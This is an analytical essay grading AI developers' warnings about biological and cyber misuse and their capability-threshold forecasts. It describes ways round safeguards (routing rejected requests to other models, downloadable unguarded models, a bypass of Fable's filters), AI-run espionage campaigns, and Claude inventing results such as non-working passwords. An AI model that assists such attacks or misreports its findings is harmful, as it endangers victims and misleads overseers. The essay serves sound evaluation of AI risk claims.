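Reports of misuse often don't distinguish asking a chatbot about weapons from planning an attack. On 25 July 2026, the last day of Amodei's window, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought even high school biology students could follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) calls the answers "workable", which is a stronger claim, because instructions can be easy to follow and still not work.

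These reports group poisons with biological weapons, although a poison that could kill one person is very different from a large-scale attack. They also can't show what the users intended. Some users may have been curious, some may have been testing the chatbot, and a few may have been dangerous. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the users to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

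Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, provides better evidence of what people have tried to do. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five biology cases, all involving researchers. In May 2026, for example, a scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application for experiments that would make a virus more harmful. Anthropic inferred that the work would take place at a military research institute.

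Anthropic banned the accounts but did not allege that the researchers meant to cause harm, since similar work can lead to vaccines. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, went further than Anthropic. He told The New York Times that the report contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Outsiders can't check his claim because Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries.

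Even on Weber's reading, the cases provide little evidence about proposition 2. The people involved were trained scientists, and helping a scientist with a grant application doesn't widen the range of people who could make a biological weapon. The cases do show that people with relevant skills want to use AI for potentially dangerous biology and will hide their purpose to get its help.

None of these accounts describes a finished weapon or an attack. A biological attack that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people would have been very hard to miss, so proposition 4 is not borne out. The verdict on the weaker version, a failed or foiled attempt in which AI supplied an essential step, is less certain because police may keep a foiled plot secret, and a court may not establish what a defendant learned from a chatbot until years after the arrest. The register should reopen the entry if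 a prosecution establishes that such an attempt took place before the deadline.

### Whether "appropriate guardrails" were in place

Amodei's warning applied only if appropriate guardrails were missing, and by July 2026 some companies had substantial ones. Anthropic lists filters that check conversations as they happen, monitoring afterwards, access controls, and rewards for people who find weaknesses. Its stricter protections had been in place since May 2025.

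Other evidence suggests that the protection was patchy. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in bypassing the models' safeguards. But they were answering scientific test questions, many of which a sensible filter might allow, so the researchers overstate their case when they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The guides that ChatGPT users obtained are more worrying, because they had asked outright about weapons and poisons.

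A guardrail on one model also does little if people can get the answer from another model. The scientist with the grant application was using a third-party platform that automatically passed rejected requests to a different AI model, according to Fox Business. One of the three models Brent and McKelvey tested was free to download, and a company can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. Amodei had warned of this danger in his testimony.

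Proposition 3 is therefore partly borne out. People outside the developers could get useful guidance on much of the work from public chatbots or a downloaded model. We don't give it the full grade because no one has yet proven that any model gets every step right.

The patchy guardrails don't affect the grades for propositions 1 and 2, which concern what happens with guardrails off. But because some capable models lacked effective protection, Amodei can't fully explain the absence of an attack by saying that the industry took his advice, and graders need not void proposition 4.

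The trial is another reason to doubt that guardrails explain the outcome. Novices using AI with the filters off completed the core tasks no more often than novices without AI, so guardrails were probably not the main thing stopping novices in mid-2025. Guardrails may have mattered more for trained people, and they may matter more for novices as models improve. The effect on trained people is uncertain, though, because a scientist who loses access to Claude still has a laboratory and colleagues.

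### The verdict on the 2023 testimony

Amodei was early and broadly right in saying that AI would fill in many of the pieces. Public evidence does not show that AI could fill in all of them by his deadline, or that it had greatly widened the range of people able to do the work.

This does little harm to Amodei's score because he warned of a substantial risk, not a likely outcome. If graders treat the full version of proposition 1 as false, his range of 10 to 50 per cent gives a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.25. A forecaster who had given it 70 per cent would score 0.49. His looser remark at the hearing, that biological risks were "likely", is too vague to score.

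Amodei's warning was also reasonable when he made it. Its main weakness was that outsiders could not check the evidence. But he stated a time frame and a condition, and he described the models of 2023 as unreliable. Two years later, specialists and experienced forecasters still expected AI to more than double the success rate in the Active Site trial. Amodei had also told the Senate that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy. The gap between results on the written tests and in the laboratory suggests he was right about that too.

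| Proposition | Did Amodei assert it? | True by July 2025? | Grade at July 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Ability.** AI can fill in all the missing pieces | As a substantial risk | Disputed | Partly borne out | Models gave expert-level answers and good guidance on much of the work, but also frequent errors |
| **2. More people.** AI greatly widens the range of capable people | As something that could follow | No | Cannot be graded from the 2025 trial | AI did not raise completion of the core tasks, but the trial used models from mid-2025 |
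| **3. Access.** Outsiders can get such a model without effective guardrails | No, this tests his condition | Disputed | Partly borne out | Some chatbots gave dangerous answers, and one capable model was free to download |
| **4. Attack.** Someone uses AI in a large-scale biological attack | No | No | Not borne out | People asked and some may have tried, but the reports describe no attack |

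## Warnings that AI would enable cyberattacks

In February 2024, OpenAI's public assessment of AI-assisted hacking was closer to a reassurance than a warning. The company had closed accounts used by hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and it reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models gave such hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities". But it also called the threats "significant and evolving", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Stops Hack Attempts by 5 State-Sponsored Cybercrime Groups*.

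By November 2025 Anthropic was giving much stronger warnings. It wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially" and would keep falling, and that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out large-scale attacks. The following April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. Without safeguards, it said, cyberattacks could become "much more frequent and destructive". In September 2026 it predicted that more attackers, from individuals to organised groups, would use AI agents to work faster and on a larger scale.

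These statements contain or imply four claims: AI helps people who already attack computers, lets unskilled people do so, can run an attack with little human work, and finds flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The table gives a test for each claim.

| Claim | Borne out if | Partly borne out if |
|---|---|---|
| Helps existing attackers | Several investigators see attackers work faster or on a larger scale with AI | Only one does |
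| Lets unskilled people attack | Someone with no earlier hacking skill uses AI to break into several organisations | One person does the work of a team, whatever their skill |
| Needs little human work | AI carries out most of a real attack, and someone other than the company that gave the warning confirms it | Only that company describes such an attack |
| Outpaces repairs | The number of serious, unrepaired flaws found by AI grows for six months | Such a backlog exists at one date |

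The developers gave no deadlines for the first three claims, so graders can check them at the end of 2025 and again in December 2026. The break-ins by AI agents during companies' own tests in July 2026 don't count, because nobody had told the agents to attack those targets.

### What attackers did with AI up to 2025

Microsoft investigated the same state-linked groups as OpenAI. Its *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported that neither company had yet seen "particularly novel or unique" attacks resulting from AI, and that attackers were using AI as another productivity tool. Almost two years later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave a similar description of the last quarter of 2025, reporting that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

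Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about 560 of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malicious software. The claim that AI helps existing attackers is therefore borne out, but it deserves only modest credit because AI was already helping ordinary programmers, and much of a hacker's work is programming.

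There is much less evidence about unskilled attackers. Anthropic concluded from the banned accounts that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised AI to carry out a series of tasks, not in technical skill. Organising AI this way still takes skill, and investigators seldom know what an attacker could do before using AI, so the claim about unskilled attackers cannot be graded at the end of 2025.

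### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The main evidence about automation in 2025 comes from one campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means three to five, the success rate was between 10 and 17 per cent. No comparable figure exists for human teams attacking similar targets, so nobody can tell whether AI made the group more or less successful.

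Some coverage did not distinguish targets from victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

In an earlier case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, people directed the attack throughout. The company estimated that in the later attack AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

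If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, each of them can do as much as five to ten people could without AI. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly told CyberScoop that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. But the percentage leaves out the preparation. People built the system that directed Claude, which Klein said was the hardest part. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that AI lets unskilled people carry out cyberattacks.

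Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, who works in Britain, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that possible victims therefore had no way to find out whether they had been targeted. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research groups.

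Others doubted that AI had contributed as much as Anthropic claimed. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but noted that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

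Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's motives. He told a US senator alarmed by Anthropic's cyberattack report that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun worked for a rival company, so readers could question his motives too.

Easterly's objection matters most for the grade. Anthropic's account is detailed and includes facts that weaken it, such as Claude's invented results, but outsiders could not check the 80 to 90 per cent figure. At the end of 2025, the evidence therefore only partly supported the claim about automation.

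### Why AI's share of attacks is hard to measure

Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each developer may see only part of it. Victims usually know even less, because a stolen password gives an intruder the same access whether a person or a program stole it.

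The company that gave the warning often supplies the case that seems to confirm it. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the most notable cases for its September 2026 report and that they "aren't typical misuse". Such cases can become more alarming over time even if AI gives each attacker no more help. If one misuse case in 500 is a serious break-in, a developer that detects 500 cases will have about one to report. If it gains customers and detects 5,000 cases, it will have about ten. The study of 832 accounts is better evidence because it was not limited to striking cases, though it leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

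News reports and incident databases can make the evidence look more independent than it is. OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, is based on a report by Google, so counting both would count the same source twice.

Security companies and police provide a better check because they investigate attacks whichever model the attacker used. Google is a partial exception because, although its Mandiant division investigates break-ins at other organisations, the company also develops frontier models and sells protection against attacks.

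### Counts of incidents and losses

If AI is making attacks more common, the effect should eventually appear in general statistics. One useful measure is how many *zero-days* attackers exploit. These are flaws unknown to the software's makers until someone finds or exploits them. Google recorded an average of at least 8 exploited a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, a rise of about 38 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. However, attackers exploited 22 in August 2026 alone. Without August, the 2026 average would be between 9 and 10, so that month accounts for roughly half of the increase.

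Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that disclosures of flaws and exploitation of them both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. The rise in exploitation is clearly bad, but more disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, which is what Anthropic wanted Mythos to achieve. The 142 per cent rise in "AI-related vulnerabilities and cyberattacks" in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) is little use for scoring the warnings because it combines flaws with attacks.

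Financial losses would be a better measure of harm, but the totals are too rough to show AI's share. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, but says this is hard to estimate. An extra $10 billion from AI would have raised that total by only 2 per cent. Some losses are easy to trace to AI, such as the bills victims receive when criminals hijack their access to AI models. Rediff reports that these bills reached $1 million in the worst cases of 2026. But these criminals were stealing access to AI, while the warnings were mainly about people using AI to carry out attacks.

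The statistics are consistent with the warnings but don't confirm them. Attackers exploited more unknown flaws in 2026, but none of the figures shows how many of the extra attacks depended on AI.

### Checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos

Outsiders could test both findings in Anthropic's April 2026 announcement: the thousands of serious flaws and the comparison with human experts.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's technical evidence. In a test on flaws that the makers of the Firefox browser had already repaired, Anthropic's previous model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning. Because they worked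 at an AI company and used an unreleased model, their results don't show what a member of the public could do.

Anthropic hired security professionals to check the flaws, and they reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports. They gave the same severity rating as Mythos in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. However, Anthropic says it sends the most severe flaws for review first, so these reports may not represent the thousands that nobody had reviewed.

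Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws without helping attackers, because over 99 per cent were still unrepaired. For some of them, it published a cryptographic hash, which is a digital fingerprint of a secret document. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone can then check that it matches the hash and therefore existed in April. This is a good model for other warnings that rest on secret evidence, because outsiders know when to expect the evidence and how to check it.

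The announcement also made a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, sound worse than the technical account did. The flaw was one of the announcement's three main examples, but Carlini and colleagues wrote that it was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, was the main independent check. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. It completed an average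 of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Neither simulation had defenders who responded to the attack, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones.

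Software maintainers confirmed the general trend. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux repaired the flaws that Anthropic used as its main examples, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. The Decoder reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux developer who had found early AI-written security reports amusing, told reporters that "the world switched" about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on reports written with AI. But very few people had access to Mythos then, so both were probably describing the effects of other models. Their experience supports Anthropic's warning about AI in general more than its claim that Mythos was exceptional.

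Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Even if four out of five were minor, 2,000 serious ones would remain. The evidence therefore supports the claim about thousands of flaws, although the count comes from Anthropic. It only partly supports the claim about human experts, because the institute compared Mythos with other models and not with a range of skilled people.

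The June figure counts flaws found, not flaws repaired. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the existing system for repairing software often can't keep up even with ordinary reports. In April, fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws had been fully repaired. That was clearly a backlog, but a model that finds thousands of flaws in a few weeks will always create one at first. Without later counts of repairs, the evidence only partly supports the claim that AI outpaces defenders.

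### Attacks in the months after the announcement

In May 2026 Google identified the first zero-day attack tool that it believed criminals had developed with AI, which they planned to use against many targets. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a system of agents that had stolen thousands of login details for a criminal seeking money. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered three more automated or AI-assisted campaigns, which the security company TrendAI had analysed.

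Google announced in November that it had found the first attack in which an AI system discovered and exploited flaws without human intervention. Anthropic had claimed a similar first a year earlier, but the attack it reported was "largely" automated and people approved the main steps. Google found the system on a server that the operator had left exposed. The operator seemed interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites.

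The FBI also warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using an automated system called ARTEX, The Blaze reports. According to the FBI, it could go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers used it in October against ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT companies, and then tried to log in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. The advisory does not say how many of those systems they entered.

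These findings come from several organisations, including a police agency that has no products to sell. By December 2026, they therefore bear out the claim that AI can run most of an attack, though people still built the systems and chose the targets. Google also noted that the automated systems sacrificed stealth for speed, which should make them easier to catch.

Anthropic's September report gives the best evidence about who can now carry out cyberattacks. It describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another attack, an intruder used one stolen access key to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three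 hours.

The claim about unskilled attackers is partly borne out. Individuals did the work of teams, but nobody has shown that they began as novices, and several of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarised Anthropic's report as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". These cases have no control group, unlike the laboratory trial in biology, so Anthropic's comparison with the previous year is a judgement rather than a measurement.

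Two findings in the report do not fit well with the Mythos warning. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or on Fable, its public version, so the attackers used weaker models. It also wrote that AI's help throughout an attack was a greater danger than its ability to turn flaws into weapons at scale, although the April announcement had focused on finding and exploiting flaws. Other evidence supports the April focus. According to TechRadar, an attacker who probably used AI hit hundreds of organisations in August 2026 through two flaws in print-server software, starting four days after the flaws were disclosed.

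Anthropic gave no date for its warning that attacks could become much more frequent and destructive. But it wrote that such abilities would spread before long and that AI would advance substantially within months, so few readers would have expected to wait more than a year. A deadline of April 2027 therefore seems fair, and the warning is still open. The rise in exploited zero-days is some evidence that attacks became more frequent, but none of the evidence shows that they became much more destructive. The warning also included a condition about safeguards, which will make it harder to grade.

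### Did the wider release undercut the warning?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing that it was withholding Mythos. Marcus argues that the release showed the original warning was publicity. He says that since GPT-2, Anthropic's founders have repeated a routine he calls "scare, hype, release".

The June release was consistent with the plan Anthropic described in April. The company wrote then that it did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone. It planned to develop new safeguards first and test them on a less capable model. A company that believed its own warning and a company seeking publicity could therefore both have released a version in June. If the chance of such a release was 60 per cent for the first company and 80 per cent for the second, the release would favour Marcus's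 explanation by only about 1.3 to one.

Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld, but it passed requests about risky subjects, including cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If this safeguard worked, most users could not get the help with hacking that had worried Anthropic in April.

On 12 June, Amazon told White House officials about a way round the safeguards, the Stimson Center reports. The government responded with export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos because complying would have been too complicated. Marcus could fairly say that Anthropic had released Fable before its safeguards were ready. But the government took the danger seriously enough to restrict the models, so the episode doesn't support his suggestion that there had been little to fear.

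No known attacks used Fable or Mythos up to August, but this is only weak evidence that the safeguards worked. Both models were unavailable for part of that time, Anthropic may have missed some misuse, and attackers were already succeeding with models that were easier to get.

Safeguards are a better answer to Marcus than repairs, despite the failure in June. Defenders of the release can plausibly argue that repairs had made Mythos less dangerous to the most important software by June, because about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had received early access. But it is unknown how many flaws had been repaired by then, and partners were still finding new ones, so the total awaiting repair may have grown.

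The original decision to restrict Mythos was reasonable. Anthropic had concrete evidence, and the AI Security Institute confirmed much of it. Anthropic also chose a middle course by giving access first to defenders, who could use the delay to repair specific flaws. During the GPT-2 delay, the public could do little except discuss the danger. The main weakness of the Mythos decision was that Anthropic set a condition for wider release but no date.

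The Stimson Center, which criticises long-term restrictions, accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that freely available models are six to nine months behind the best ones. If he is right, models as capable as Mythos Preview should become free to download between October 2026 and January 2027. Restricting access could give defenders a few months, but after that their safety would depend on how many security flaws they had fixed.

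| Proposition | Did developers assert it? | Grade at end of 2025 | Grade at December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps existing attackers | Yes | Borne out | Borne out | Several companies saw attackers become more productive |
| AI lets unskilled people attack | As a possibility | Cannot be graded | Partly borne out | Individuals did the work of teams, but their earlier skill is unknown |
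| AI runs most of an attack with little human work | Yes, by Anthropic | Partly borne out | Borne out | Google and others confirmed in 2026 what only Anthropic had described in 2025 |
| AI finds serious flaws faster than defenders repair them | By implication | Not yet asserted | Partly borne out | There was a large backlog in April 2026, but no later count of repairs |
| Mythos found thousands of serious flaws | Yes | Not yet asserted | Borne out | Partners found over 10,000, by Anthropic's count |
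| AI outdoes all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws | Yes | Not yet asserted | Partly borne out | British tests showed a large advance, but not against defended systems or a range of human experts |
| Attacks become much more frequent and destructive by April 2027 | As a possibility, without safeguards | Not yet asserted | Still open | Attackers exploited more zero-days, but there is no good measure of the damage |

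## Forecasts tied to developers' own capability thresholds

Developers also forecast when their models will reach levels of danger that the developers have defined. The same developer runs the test and announces the result, whereas a forecast of harm comes true when something happens to people outside the company. A company that predicts a model will reach a level this year can make the forecast come true by announcing before the year ends that one has.

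A developer might have reasons to announce too early or too late that its model has crossed a threshold. Crossing one can attract publicity, but it also brings extra safeguards and delays. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities or test for them too little.

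### What the levels mean

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program would be ASL-1, and the chatbots of 2023 were ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

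According to a footnote in the same policy, "ASL-3" mainly refers to a set of safety measures, and only loosely to a model that needs them. "Reaching ASL-3" can therefore mean that a model is dangerous or just that the company has switched on stricter safeguards. By 2025 Anthropic's rules required those safeguards even for a model that it had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold, so a model could have them without being dangerous.

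OpenAI's scale includes "High" and "Critical". In its 2025 framework, a model was High in biology if it could meaningfully help people who have basic training create known biological threats. A model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

### The forecasts and the declarations

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic saw "a real risk" that the next generation of models would qualify for ASL-3, and expected the ASL-3 rules to matter within "the next year or two". The next generation, Claude 3, appeared in March 2024 and fell short of even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biological risk, according to Ho and Berg. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) was vaguer about timing, saying only that the threats would probably become very serious at "some unknown point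 in the near future".

In spring 2024, on The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, Amodei said that ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year" and that ASL-4 could arrive "anywhere from 2025 to 2028", according to a reposted transcript, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. That November, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would not be surprised at all to reach ASL-3 in 2025. He added that he would be very surprised if "it" took until 2030, but Fridman had asked about both levels, so a compiler should not record this as a forecast of ASL-4. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic might reach ASL-3 that year.

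Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first such deployment according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It released a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presented the safeguards as a precaution that the company might remove if further tests showed Opus 4 didn't need them. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, went further, calling Opus 4 the first Anthropic model to "trigger" the protections, which suggests that it had crossed the threshold.

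The safeguards came 20 months after the 2023 policy and within the period Amodei had given Klein. His 2024 forecast deserves more credit than the one from March 2025, because by March 2025 Anthropic had already said that its next models might need ASL-3 protection. The forecasts all concern one event that Anthropic controlled, so they are not independent successes.

OpenAI's forecasts looked less far ahead. In June 2025 it said it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, and in July it treated ChatGPT Agent as High. In December it said it was preparing for new models to reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in that area. Both designations were precautions. A company has often seen early versions of its next release when it makes a forecast, so being right a month or two ahead shows little forecasting skill.

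On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level.

### What "cannot rule out" means

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, it means its tests did not show that the model lacks that ability. Later evidence that the model was safe hardly contradicts this, because most models that don't pass a cautious test may be safe.

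Suppose a company tests 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. The test clears 54 of the 90 safe models and none of the dangerous ones. The company then has to say that it "cannot rule out" danger from the other 46. Each of these statements is correct, but 36 of them, or 78 per cent, are about safe models. If models improve until nearly all of them do well on the test, it might clear only nine of the safe ones. The company would then say "cannot rule out" about 91 models, of which only 11 per cent would be dangerous, barely more than the 10 per cent among all the models tested.

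A critic can refute a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger only by showing that the evidence available at the time was enough to rule it out. Even that depends on how thoroughly the company tested the model, since a company that ran no tests could truthfully say the same about any model.

Other people also tend to drop the phrase's caution when they repeat it. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but the headline of Nolan's report said the agent "has the ability to aid" such work.

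To make the statement gradable, the developer should add a probability, a deciding observation and a date. For Opus 4, Anthropic could have written something like this:

> We estimate a 20 per cent chance that Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, would at least double the share of people with a basic science degree who can complete a set of virology tasks. A laboratory trial with 300 people in each group will settle the question by the end of 2026.

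The forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04 if the trial showed no doubling and 0.64 if it showed one. If nobody ran the trial by the deadline, the register should list the statement as unresolved and include each developer's share of unresolved statements. Otherwise a developer could look cautious indefinitely without risking being wrong.

OpenAI took 25 days to move Astra from "cannot rule out" to a designation. Anthropic took longer to settle the question for Opus 4. More than three months after the model's release, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still described the safeguards as precautionary.

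### The tests behind the biology declarations

Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Four of the eight companies had apparently published nothing on whether they ran such tests.

The most common tests were sets of questions that a computer can mark. They made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Models soon reached nearly perfect scores on most of the published tests. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because a quiz leaves out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. One test asks models to spot errors that its designers added to published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could look up the correct version.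 Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions, more informative.

Outsiders could not judge many other tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, volunteers drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the company set the threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement over the group that had only internet access. That group scored 25 per cent, so the threshold would be 125 per cent. Anthropic did not say whether the scale goes above 100. The company could reasonably withhold dangerous details, but disclosing the scale's range would reveal little that is dangerous.

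Companies also use different tests, which makes their declarations hard to compare. Ho and Berg thought OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies knew how o4-mini would do on Anthropic's trial. Two equally dangerous models could therefore end up on different sides of their makers' thresholds.

Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic "largely justified" in activating the safeguards. The tests made the danger plausible but did not establish it, and the laboratory trials that might have settled the question were expensive and slow.

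Anthropic makes a similar case for acting before there is proof. It describes a biological catastrophe as unlikely but says a virus could spread far beyond its first target. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some practical obstacles. Within a year, Claude went from below the expert score on the virology test to comfortably above it. In the planning trial, volunteers had up to two days, and biodefence experts graded their work. Volunteers with Claude scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the internet.

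Anthropic also reported a 2024 laboratory trial that did not support its case. The trial had eight participants, and Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. Both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that practical skill may be less of a barrier than sceptics think. But the tasks were basic, and eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Under the rule p > C/(rL), precautions can be justified even when the evidence is weak. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent 20 per cent of the damage from a $200 billion catastrophe. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is above 0.125 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has the dangerous ability, the safeguards are worthwhile if the yearly chance of a catastrophe given that ability is above about 0.6 per cent. A sceptic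 could fairly reply that the real chance is lower than that.

The safeguards seem to have had modest drawbacks. Anthropic said that its new filters blocked only a narrow class of information and needed a moderate amount of extra computing, though they would sometimes block legitimate questions. The case for the safeguards is therefore good. Anthropic did not go so far as to tell the public that the model was dangerous.

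### When the definition changes

Amodei's forecast for ASL-4 runs until the end of 2028, but the meaning of the level has kept changing. The table shows how he described it in three talks and interviews, and the nearest equivalent in Anthropic's current policy.

| Date | What would count |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI has nearly human-level autonomy, or becomes the world's main source of a serious security threat |
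| Spring 2024 | AI lets states greatly increase their military capabilities, or comes close to being able to copy itself and survive in the wild |
| November 2024 | AI helps a state that already has the knowledge, becomes the main source of such a risk, or speeds up AI research |
| 2026 (CB-2) | AI significantly helps people to make novel chemical or biological weapons |

The last row comes from the third version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026. An unofficial copy, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the rewrite was meant to deal with practical problems in the old system. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic now uses two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

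The change in the description of ASL-4 could decide the grade. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed CB-2. That finding falls well short of ASL-4 under the November 2023 "main source" test, but comes close under the spring 2024 description if the attackers include states and "significantly" is as strong as "greatly".

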